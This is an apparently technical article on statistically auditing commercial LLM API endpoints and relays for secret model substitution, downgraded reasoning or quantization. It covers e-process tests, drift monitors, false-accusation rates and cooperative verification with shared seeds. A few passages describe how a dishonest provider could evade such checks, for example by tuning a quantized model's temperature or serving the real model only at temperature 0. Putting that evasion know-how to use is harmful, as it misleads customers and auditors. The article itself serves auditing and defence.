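Sequential tests based on betting avoid this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation. The bets are fair if the null is true, so on average the wealth doesn't grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% test, the auditor flags the endpoint when the wealth reaches 20.

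Such a wealth record is called an e-process, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) defines as a sequence whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at any stopping time. The auditor can therefore check the record after every answer and stop for any reason, including running out of money.

For example, an auditor sends each question to both the reference and the audited endpoint and compares each answer with the stored answer. If both match or both fail to match, the wealth stays the same. If only the audited endpoint fails, the auditor multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and if only the reference fails, by 0.5. When both endpoints serve the same model with the same settings, these last two outcomes are equally likely, so their average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.

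| Questions only the audited endpoint failed | Questions only the reference failed | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 28.8 |

The auditor stops at the last row. If the reference fails 3% of questions and the audited endpoint fails 20%, reaching that point takes about 48 questions on average. If the audited endpoint fails only 8%, it takes about 240. An endpoint that serves the claimed model may never trigger a stop, so the auditor also needs to set a maximum number of questions.

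Being able to stop early reduces the test's power somewhat. It takes eight one-sided failures in a row to bring the wealth above 20, while an ordinary paired test planned for five such questions would reject after five failures (p = 3%). If several questions share a request, the auditor should place one bet per request, since errors on those questions may occur together.

Wealth grows fastest when the auditor bets a fraction 2θ − 1 of it each time, where θ is the share of decisive comparisons that go the expected way. The auditor rarely knows θ in advance, so *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) spreads the initial wealth evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. Six wins in a row then give a wealth of 18.1, and seven give 31.9.

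Their test checks whether a relay delivers the reasoning effort a customer paid for, and it reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the relay cheats. It sends the same puzzle twice, once at the paid effort and once at a lower one, in random order. If the relay secretly reduces the paid effort to the lower level, either answer is equally likely to be better. A wealth of 20 is therefore evidence that the relay delivers the paid effort. Zhang and colleagues certified 20 of the 27 models they tried, one with only 14 requests. On a relay they controlled, 3.7% of the downgraded services passed, within the 5% limit. A failure to reach 20 is weaker evidence, because the test can also run out of budget on an honest relay.

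When auditing several endpoints, the auditor can apply a Bonferroni correction to the wealth threshold. With 28 endpoints, the wealth for each one must reach 28 × 20 = 560. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) discusses ways to merge evidence from many streams into one test of the hypothesis that nothing has changed anywhere. A merged test can detect a problem that affects many endpoints slightly, but by itself it doesn't identify which endpoints are affected.

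### A tolerance for small differences

Given enough questions, an exact sequential test will probably flag an honest endpoint whose system prompt differs from the reference's, however small the effect.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, add a tolerance, ε. Their test sends the same prompt to a baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier answers, learns to exaggerate any difference between the two sets of scores. The wealth is then multiplied by

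(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε. This distance is the largest average gap that any network of the permitted kind could find between them.

With ε = 0.0038, dividing by exp(ε) at every bet reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the bets must otherwise multiply the wealth by about 900 for it to reach 20. A difference smaller than ε can't overcome this reduction in the long run, but a larger one eventually can.

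Richter and colleagues chose values of ε by measuring harmless changes. For toxicity, they used 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation quality, they used 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. An API auditor could likewise measure the distances for a list of accepted configurations and set ε to the largest.

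With ε at zero, false-alarm rates stayed below 5% for three models. Using up to 2,000 prompts per test, the test also detected almost 80% of even the subtlest versions of Llama 3 whose safety training the researchers had removed. With ε at 0.0038, it still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on other tasks. Detection fell as ε approached each version's actual distance from the original.

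The tolerance is estimated from a limited number of answers, so it may be inaccurate. In two cases, the test flagged 3 of 24 comparisons that should have passed. At a true rate of 5%, at least three would be flagged about 12% of the time, so this may be chance. The choice of score matters more for an API audit. A cheap substitute that is no more toxic than the advertised model will pass a toxicity test, and Richter and colleagues warn that their test may miss isolated changes such as backdoors.

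### How live monitors set their rules

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints every hour, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or roughly 375,000 checks. A 5% test would have raised about 19,000 false alarms. Even a limit of three standard deviations would have raised about 500 if the statistic followed a normal distribution.

They used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. The first condition prevents false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy, and the second excludes shifts that are statistically clear but small. The rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of these changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint.

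A difference of 1.0 means that the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The live rule therefore probably misses many of the small changes that the same method detects in the laboratory. It can also miss a gradual change, because it compares each day's answers only with the previous day's. If a provider moves traffic to a new model at 5% a day, every comparison may look normal. Also comparing new answers with the oldest baseline would help.

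The B3IT study, which monitored prompts with nearly tied first tokens, checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Because it used fewer samples per check, it counted a change only if the average distance from the original answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. This rule removes one-day noise, but it delays every detection and excludes changes near the beginning or end of the period.

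Eight endpoints met the rule. Together AI's public changelog confirms the change at one of them, where Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was redirected to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The changelog also lists the replacement of DeepSeek-V3-0324 with a later version, which may explain similar changes that B3IT found on two other hosts.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over time instead. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests to an endpoint, typically every few hours, and converts the answers into numerical vectors. A permutation test compares each batch with a baseline batch. The monitor combines the p-values using e-values, a measure of evidence, and declares a change when the total passes a fixed limit. The latest batch then becomes the new baseline.

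In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, a different serving engine and 8-bit quantization in the next batch. Detecting a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 batches, or 14,400 requests, because no single batch gave enough evidence and it had to accumulate across batches.

A monitor can raise false alarms if it combines p-values incorrectly. One standard conversion turns a p-value p into an e-value of 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. If three batches each have a p-value of 0.01, multiplying their e-values gives 125, far above the alarm threshold of 20. But the product is valid only if each batch provides new evidence, and all three batches share one baseline. If that baseline happened to be unusual, every later p-value will be low for the same reason. For a fixed number of batches, averaging the e-values is safe however the batches depend on each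 other, but here the average is only 5.

### Without ground truth

Neither Chauvin team knew when the providers had changed something, so their counts of 37 and 8 can't be converted into false-alarm rates, and nobody knows how many changes the monitors missed. The first monitor flagged 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, and the second, B3IT, flagged about 2.4. B3IT may be more sensitive, may raise more false alarms, or may have watched less stable endpoints.

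The confirmed Mistral replacement shows that B3IT can detect a real substitution on a commercial endpoint, but it doesn't validate the other seven detections. A lack of alarms also doesn't rule out changes. Log-probability tracking found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint-year.

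An auditor can create some ground truth by monitoring a private server, as Leshin and colleagues did, and making known changes at known times. Long periods without changes are just as important, because they test for false alarms. To show that false alarms account for at most a tenth of the rate in the log-probability study, an auditor would need to monitor unchanged endpoints for about 35 endpoint-years without an alarm.

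A detected change may be real but harmless. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. For Kimi-K2-0905, the monitor flagged a change in nearly every batch from DeepInfra in November 2025, while the model developer's endpoint was completely stable. An endpoint that changes at every check probably has unstable serving infrastructure or mixed routing, and the auditor should measure how much its outputs normally vary before treating each alarm as a new event.

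### When the reference gets old

Stored reference answers become outdated if the official endpoint changes. Fang and colleagues measured this by repeatedly testing 16 reference endpoints against each endpoint's earliest answers, starting on 15 March 2026.

| Time of retest | Endpoints flagged | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Up to week 7 | None of 16 | All remained within their thresholds |
| Week 9 | Two | Qwen3.5-397B: mismatches rose from 1.7% to 7.8% (p = 0.023). LLaMA-4-Scout: borderline (p = 0.046) |
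| Day 179 | One of 11 | GLM-5: mismatches rose from 4.2% to 16.5% (p below one in a billion) |

Neither week-9 result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0031. But Fang and colleagues reproduced the Qwen shift on the official API, so it was probably real. The GLM-5 result is far too strong to be due to chance.

For GLM-5, KBF's rule gives a cut-off of about 39 mismatches in 405 questions. By September, the official endpoint had about 67 mismatches with the March answers, so a relay that forwarded every request to it would have failed an audit based on those answers.

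Results from other probes can go out of date faster. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports an endpoint whose answers to 33.6% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from its answers two months earlier. Normal variation would have produced about 2%. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates about two weeks apart, and its accuracy at low reasoning effort ranged from 71% to 87%. The gap between high and low effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points, so a gap measured on one date would have been a poor baseline for another.

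### Interleaving the queries

The auditor can avoid comparing results from different dates by sending each question to the reference and the audited endpoint within moments of each other. Suppose the reference had 3 mismatches on Monday, and an official update on Tuesday raises that number to 8. An honest relay audited on Wednesday would have about 8 mismatches, which looks suspicious compared with Monday's 3. With interleaved queries, the reference would also have about 8.

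The auditor should choose at random which endpoint receives each question first. If the reference endpoint always came first, order effects, such as those from rate limits or work cached from the first request, would look like a difference between models. Random order also spreads the effects of changing server load over both endpoints.

Interleaving roughly doubles the cost. At the September prices, a daily KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $490 a year instead of $245. It is cheaper to audit with stored answers and query the reference again only after a flag, but this could miss a substitution if the stored answers are out of date.

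The old answers are still useful, because comparing them with fresh ones shows which endpoint moved:

| Fresh reference answers compared with stored ones | Audited endpoint compared with fresh reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No detectable change |
| Same | Different | The audited endpoint uses another model or configuration |
| Different | Same | The official endpoint changed and the relay follows it |
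| Different | Different | The relay may still serve the earlier version; compare it with the stored answers |

"Same" here means within the threshold, so a small or partial substitution can still be present.

### When to re-enrol the probes

Re-enrolling a reference means generating and screening a new set of questions on it, then measuring its self-noise again. Fang and colleagues recommend periodic retests, and new probes when the reference's behavior changes. Their results suggest checking a KBF reference at least every few weeks. An auditor should also check it after an announced update and before publishing any flag, and re-enrol it if it fails twice on fresh answers.

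B3IT may have to find new prompts after every model change, because the old ties can disappear. Stability Monitor keeps the same prompts and replaces only the baseline answers. For IRIS, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* suggests refreshing the reference data in the background so that each new audit can use the latest version.

Re-enrolling too readily can hide a slow change. If an endpoint's mismatch rate rises by one point a month and the auditor resets the baseline every month, each comparison looks normal even after a year. The auditor should keep the original questions and answers and occasionally test the endpoint against them. New baselines must come from the trusted reference, because if the endpoint is already serving a substituted model, a baseline taken from it would make later audits accept the substitute.

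Every restart also gives a sequential test another chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent restarts a year at the 5% level could produce at least one false alarm in up to 46% of years. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% level by 12 for each test, which raises the required wealth from 20 to 240. In the earlier example with mismatch rates of 3% and 20%, the average audit would then need about 88 questions instead of 48.

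## From a flag to a justified accusation

Before accusing a provider, an auditor needs to know what share of flagged endpoints really serve a substituted model. That share depends on how common substitution is as well as on the test's false-alarm rate, so a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 95% of flags are right.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, and 100 of them substitute. With a power of 95%, the audit flags 95 of those. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 140 flags, or 68%, are right, so nearly one accusation in three would hit an honest provider. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there are 9 false flags, and 91% of the flags are right. In general,

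share of flags that are right = πP / (πP + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of endpoints that substitute, P is the power and F is the false-alarm rate. The table keeps the power at 95%.

| Endpoints that substitute | Flags that are right, at a 5% false-alarm rate | At a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% |

Lower power also makes a flag less reliable. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 example, when a relay diverted 10% of requests, the audit detected it at most 32% of the time. If every dishonest endpoint behaved like that relay, only 42% of flags in the middle row would be correct at a 5% false-alarm rate.

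Nobody knows what share of endpoints substitute another model, and F has to be the rate at which honest endpoints are flagged as they run in practice, including any wrappers. At the flag rates for Model Equality Testing in the wrapper tests by Fang and colleagues, a flag would leave a 10% prior probability of substitution unchanged.

### Seven checks after a flag

The first six checks can be done without alerting the provider.

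1. Rerun the audit with fresh answers from both endpoints, collected at the same time. A second failure makes bad luck unlikely and rules out an outdated reference.
2. Pin the provider route. A gateway may send requests for one model name to several hosts, so the answers may be a mixture. Fang and colleagues fixed the host for each reference and turned off fallback routing, which tries another host when the first is unavailable. Relays rarely allow this, but the auditor can query the reference through each official host. This removes ordinary differences between hosts as an explanation.
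3. Test whether the endpoint obeys the temperature setting. If it doesn't, the audit may have compared the same model at two temperatures. *API-TAIL* uses 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1, looks at the first 16 tokens of the answers, and applies Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. One way to do this is to send each prompt twice at each temperature and count the matching pairs. If 18 of 20 pairs match at temperature 0 and 6 of 20 at temperature 1, the setting clearly works (p = 0.0002). With 15 and 12 matches, it may not (p = 0.5). Six of the 36 endpoints in that study ignored the setting.
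4. Run the reference under every accepted configuration, including any system prompt the provider publishes. If one of them reproduces the mismatches, the auditor has a harmless explanation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a local copy, and three differed noticeably. Two of those three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template (the format that marks who is speaking) with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.
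5. Use a second method with a different kind of probe, in case the first set of probes was at fault. If the second test also has 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent, a second flag raises the 68% to 98%. But if one hidden system prompt can trigger both tests, the second flag adds little. A test of factual recall is therefore better paired with tool choices or token counts than with another set of facts.
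6. Read the provider's changelog, documentation and status page. They may reveal an announced update, disclosed quantization or a known fault.
7. Ask the provider, and include the prompts, answers and times. Only the provider can see some causes, such as the failed machine that led Parasail to switch hardware.

The auditor should save all the evidence before the last step, because a provider that learns of an audit can change the endpoint.

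A provider might not explain a change. Of the four providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't share details. This isn't evidence of substitution, since an honest company may also keep its operations private, but the auditor can report that the provider didn't explain the change.

### When answers get worse without a swap

In August 2025, Claude users began complaining that its answers had become worse, and they were right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs.

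The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second began on 25 August, when a faulty setting on one type of server made unlikely tokens much too probable, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third was a compiler bug that could exclude the most likely token. It depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next.

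An audit that detected these changes would have been correct to report a difference, but by Anthropic's account it would have been wrong to accuse the company of secretly switching to a cheaper model. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm this, but the postmortem gives specific causes and repair dates.

The incident also shows how the checks can mislead. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If a relay had bought its access through Vertex AI, its customers would have been almost unaffected while the developer's own API was degraded. An auditor using that API as the reference could have flagged the relay, even though the relay was serving the less degraded version. Querying two official routes would show that the reference had the problem.

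The routing was also "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An auditor with a single account could therefore see far more of the fault than the average customer, or none of it. Spreading an audit over several accounts and sessions gives a more representative sample.

Public notices can arrive late, so an auditor who finds nothing in the changelog should look again a few weeks later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the root causes of the quality problems, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. The company's own evaluations had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

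### Flags on commercial relays

Chance can't explain most of the seven flags that KBF raised on 28 relay endpoints, but the individual flags differ greatly in strength.

| Flagged endpoint | Mismatch rate (self-noise) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Platform 5 | 47.9% (4.3%) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Platform 5 | 43.8% (1.3%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Platform 1 | 19.7% (4.3%) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Platform 1 | 13.4% (1.3%) | 3 |
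| GLM-4.7, Platform 2 | 17.4% (4.6%) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Platform 11 | 9.0% (4.3%), near the threshold | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Platform 2 | 8.2% (4.3%), near the threshold | 1 |

The Platform 5 results are hard to explain without a different model. In the wrapper tests, even an instruction to give approximate answers raised the mismatch rate only to 20%, while different models usually produced rates between 21% and 56%. The Platform 1 and GLM-4.7 results could come from partial substitution, a closely related model or an unusually disruptive system prompt. The last two flags are weak enough to justify only a repeat audit.

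Across the survey's 11 platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, and ten of them were Claude Opus or Sonnet endpoints. Seven platforms sold both models in a cheap tier and an expensive one. On these platforms, KBF flagged Opus in five of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive tiers, and Sonnet in two of the cheap tiers and one of the expensive tiers. Average mismatch rates were about 16% in the cheap tiers and 5% to 8% in the expensive ones.

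A wrapper that a platform adds to all its traffic would affect both tiers, so it can't explain this gap. The platform may serve a cheaper model on the cheap tier, or it may buy the real one from a different supplier that adds its own instructions. Running the third and fourth checks on both tiers would help distinguish these explanations.

Chance is an even less plausible explanation for the flags Gao and colleagues raised on 11 of 31 endpoints. If their ten repeated tests were independent, an honest endpoint would fail five or more of them about once in 40 million audits. Repetition can't rule out a lasting difference in settings, though, so the temperature check should come first for the Perplexity endpoints, whose answers were less varied.

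### Shadow APIs in research papers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of evidence in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to official models in restricted regions without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers, starting from the public code of papers at two 2024 conferences. They then audited eight models on each of three services, 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025.

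The main identity test, LLMmap, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

To check the error rates, Zhang and colleagues built three honest endpoints and three that substituted another model. LLMmap falsely flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions, while Model Equality Testing falsely flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. But three honest endpoints can't represent the variety of real relays. In the wrapper tests by Fang and colleagues, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 honest endpoints. At that rate, it would flag about 15 of 24 honest relays. The rate probably doesn't apply directly to real relays, since LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints in the shadow API study, but the true rate for honest relays could be well above 3%.

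The 11 mismatches also point to different causes.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash | A larger or newer relative | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

A relay has little obvious reason to serve a larger model than it sells, so the first row may reflect confusion between relatives or a redirected model name. In the second row, DeepSeek-Reasoner is the thinking mode and DeepSeek-Chat is the non-thinking mode. One service scored 38.9 percentage points lower than the official DeepSeek-Reasoner on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The customer didn't get the reasoning they paid for, but a disabled setting could be the cause.

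The GPT-5 results show why a second kind of probe matters. LLMmap matched two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But their accuracy on AIME was only 2.2 to 7.8 points lower, and Zhang and colleagues point out that replacing GPT-5 with such a small model should have caused a much larger drop. LLMmap reports the nearest model in its library even when the real one is missing, and both endpoints were much further from their nearest match than the official GPT-5 was from its own. Model Equality Testing also found differences on both. The evidence therefore supports "inconsistent with GPT-5" but not "running GLM-4-9B".

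The case against the GPT-4o-mini endpoint that resembled Qwen2.5-7B is stronger. Model Equality Testing rejected the endpoint on both benchmarks, and its mathematics results fell sharply. When tested separately, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4% for the official GPT-4o-mini. On the GPQA science questions, the two models differed by less than two points, so an auditor who checked only that benchmark might have missed the swap.

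Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite problem. LLMmap recognized the model on all three services, but the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.8% on the official API to about 37% on these services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have disabled or reduced the model's thinking to save money. All three services lost almost the same amount, so a shared supplier is another possibility. An audit that tested only identity would have passed these endpoints, even though their customers received much worse answers.

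Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one model's name matches a different model. They say such a match supports but doesn't prove the model's identity, and doesn't establish intent. They recommend avoiding any endpoint that fails one stage of their checks. That rule is sensible for a researcher choosing a service but too weak a basis for an accusation, since 19% of honest endpoints would fail at least one of four independent tests at the 5% level.

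### What a cooperating provider can prove

A provider can make an audit far more precise by sharing the random numbers used for sampling. *DiFR* calls this method Token-DiFR. Many serving engines choose a token by adding a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, to each logit zᵢ and picking the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T · gᵢ

A verifier who knows the seed for the random numbers can recompute the totals with a trusted copy of the model and see which token should have been selected.

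In the Australian capital example, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the shared seed gives random numbers of 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding these to the logits gives 2.1, 2.0 and −0.3, so the answer should be Canberra. If the provider returns Sydney, its total is only 0.1 below Canberra's, and a numerical difference might explain that. If it returns Melbourne, the gap is 2.4, which is very hard to explain that way. Without the seed, the auditor would know only that Melbourne had a 9% probability.

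The verifier caps extreme values of these gaps, then averages them over many tokens. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the agreed settings. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the full-precision model almost perfectly with 300 tokens, and usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a lower-precision cache. A small temperature change was harder to detect, and for one model running on a mixture of GPU types, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a change from 1.0 to 1.1 even with 10,000 tokens.

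Shared seeds also make cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its answers were, on average, as surprising as the real model's. This defeated a test based on average surprisal but not Token-DiFR, which checks each token against the one the seed should have produced.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, needs more cooperation from the provider, who sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations for the verifier to compare with their own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The record doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run someone else's text through the right model. But that would require the computation that a cheating provider wants to avoid.

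Both versions require the model's weights, so customers can't use them to check Claude or GPT. The developer could check its own hosts, but customers would have to trust its report. For open-weight models, Token-DiFR works without a shared seed at temperature 0, which is how Karvonen and colleagues tested the five Llama hosts. Groq's results were close to full precision and SiliconFlow's were close to 8-bit weights, as each advertised. A dishonest provider could still pass by serving the real model only at temperature 0.

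### Wording the verdict

A verdict should name the endpoint, dates and reference, and claim no more than the checks support. The following examples use invented results for the 224 Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions. If the endpoint passes, the auditor could write:

> From 3 to 9 March, the endpoint's answers were consistent with the Claude Sonnet 4.6 reference. It had 5 mismatches in 224 answers, below the cut-off of 16. An audit of this size would usually miss a relay that sent 10% of requests to another model.

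The dates and the last sentence matter because relays can use a good result in their advertising. Zhang and colleagues found several services displaying "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but passing a test in March doesn't show that a service would still pass in April.

If the endpoint fails repeatedly and the checks don't explain why, the auditor could write:

> The endpoint was inconsistent with the reference. On 3 and 9 March, it had 31 and 28 mismatches in 224 answers, above the cut-off of 16. The reference had 3 and 4 when queried at the same time. The endpoint applied the temperature setting, and none of the six accepted configurations gave a similar result. The cause is unknown, but it could be a hidden system prompt, a serving fault or a different model. The provider received the data on 10 March and had not replied by 24 March.

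The strongest verdict requires direct evidence of which model answered, such as routing records or the provider's confirmation. A close statistical match to another model can support that evidence but shouldn't replace it.

> The auditors established that, from 3 to 20 March, the endpoint sold as Model A answered the audited requests with Model B. The provider's routing records show this, and the answers matched the Model B reference in two separate runs. The auditors did not examine whether the provider meant to mislead customers.

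A provider can substitute a model without committing fraud. Together AI, for example, listed its Mistral replacement in a public changelog. An auditor who has established a substitution can say that the model changed, but accusing the provider of deception also requires evidence of what it knew and what it told its customers.
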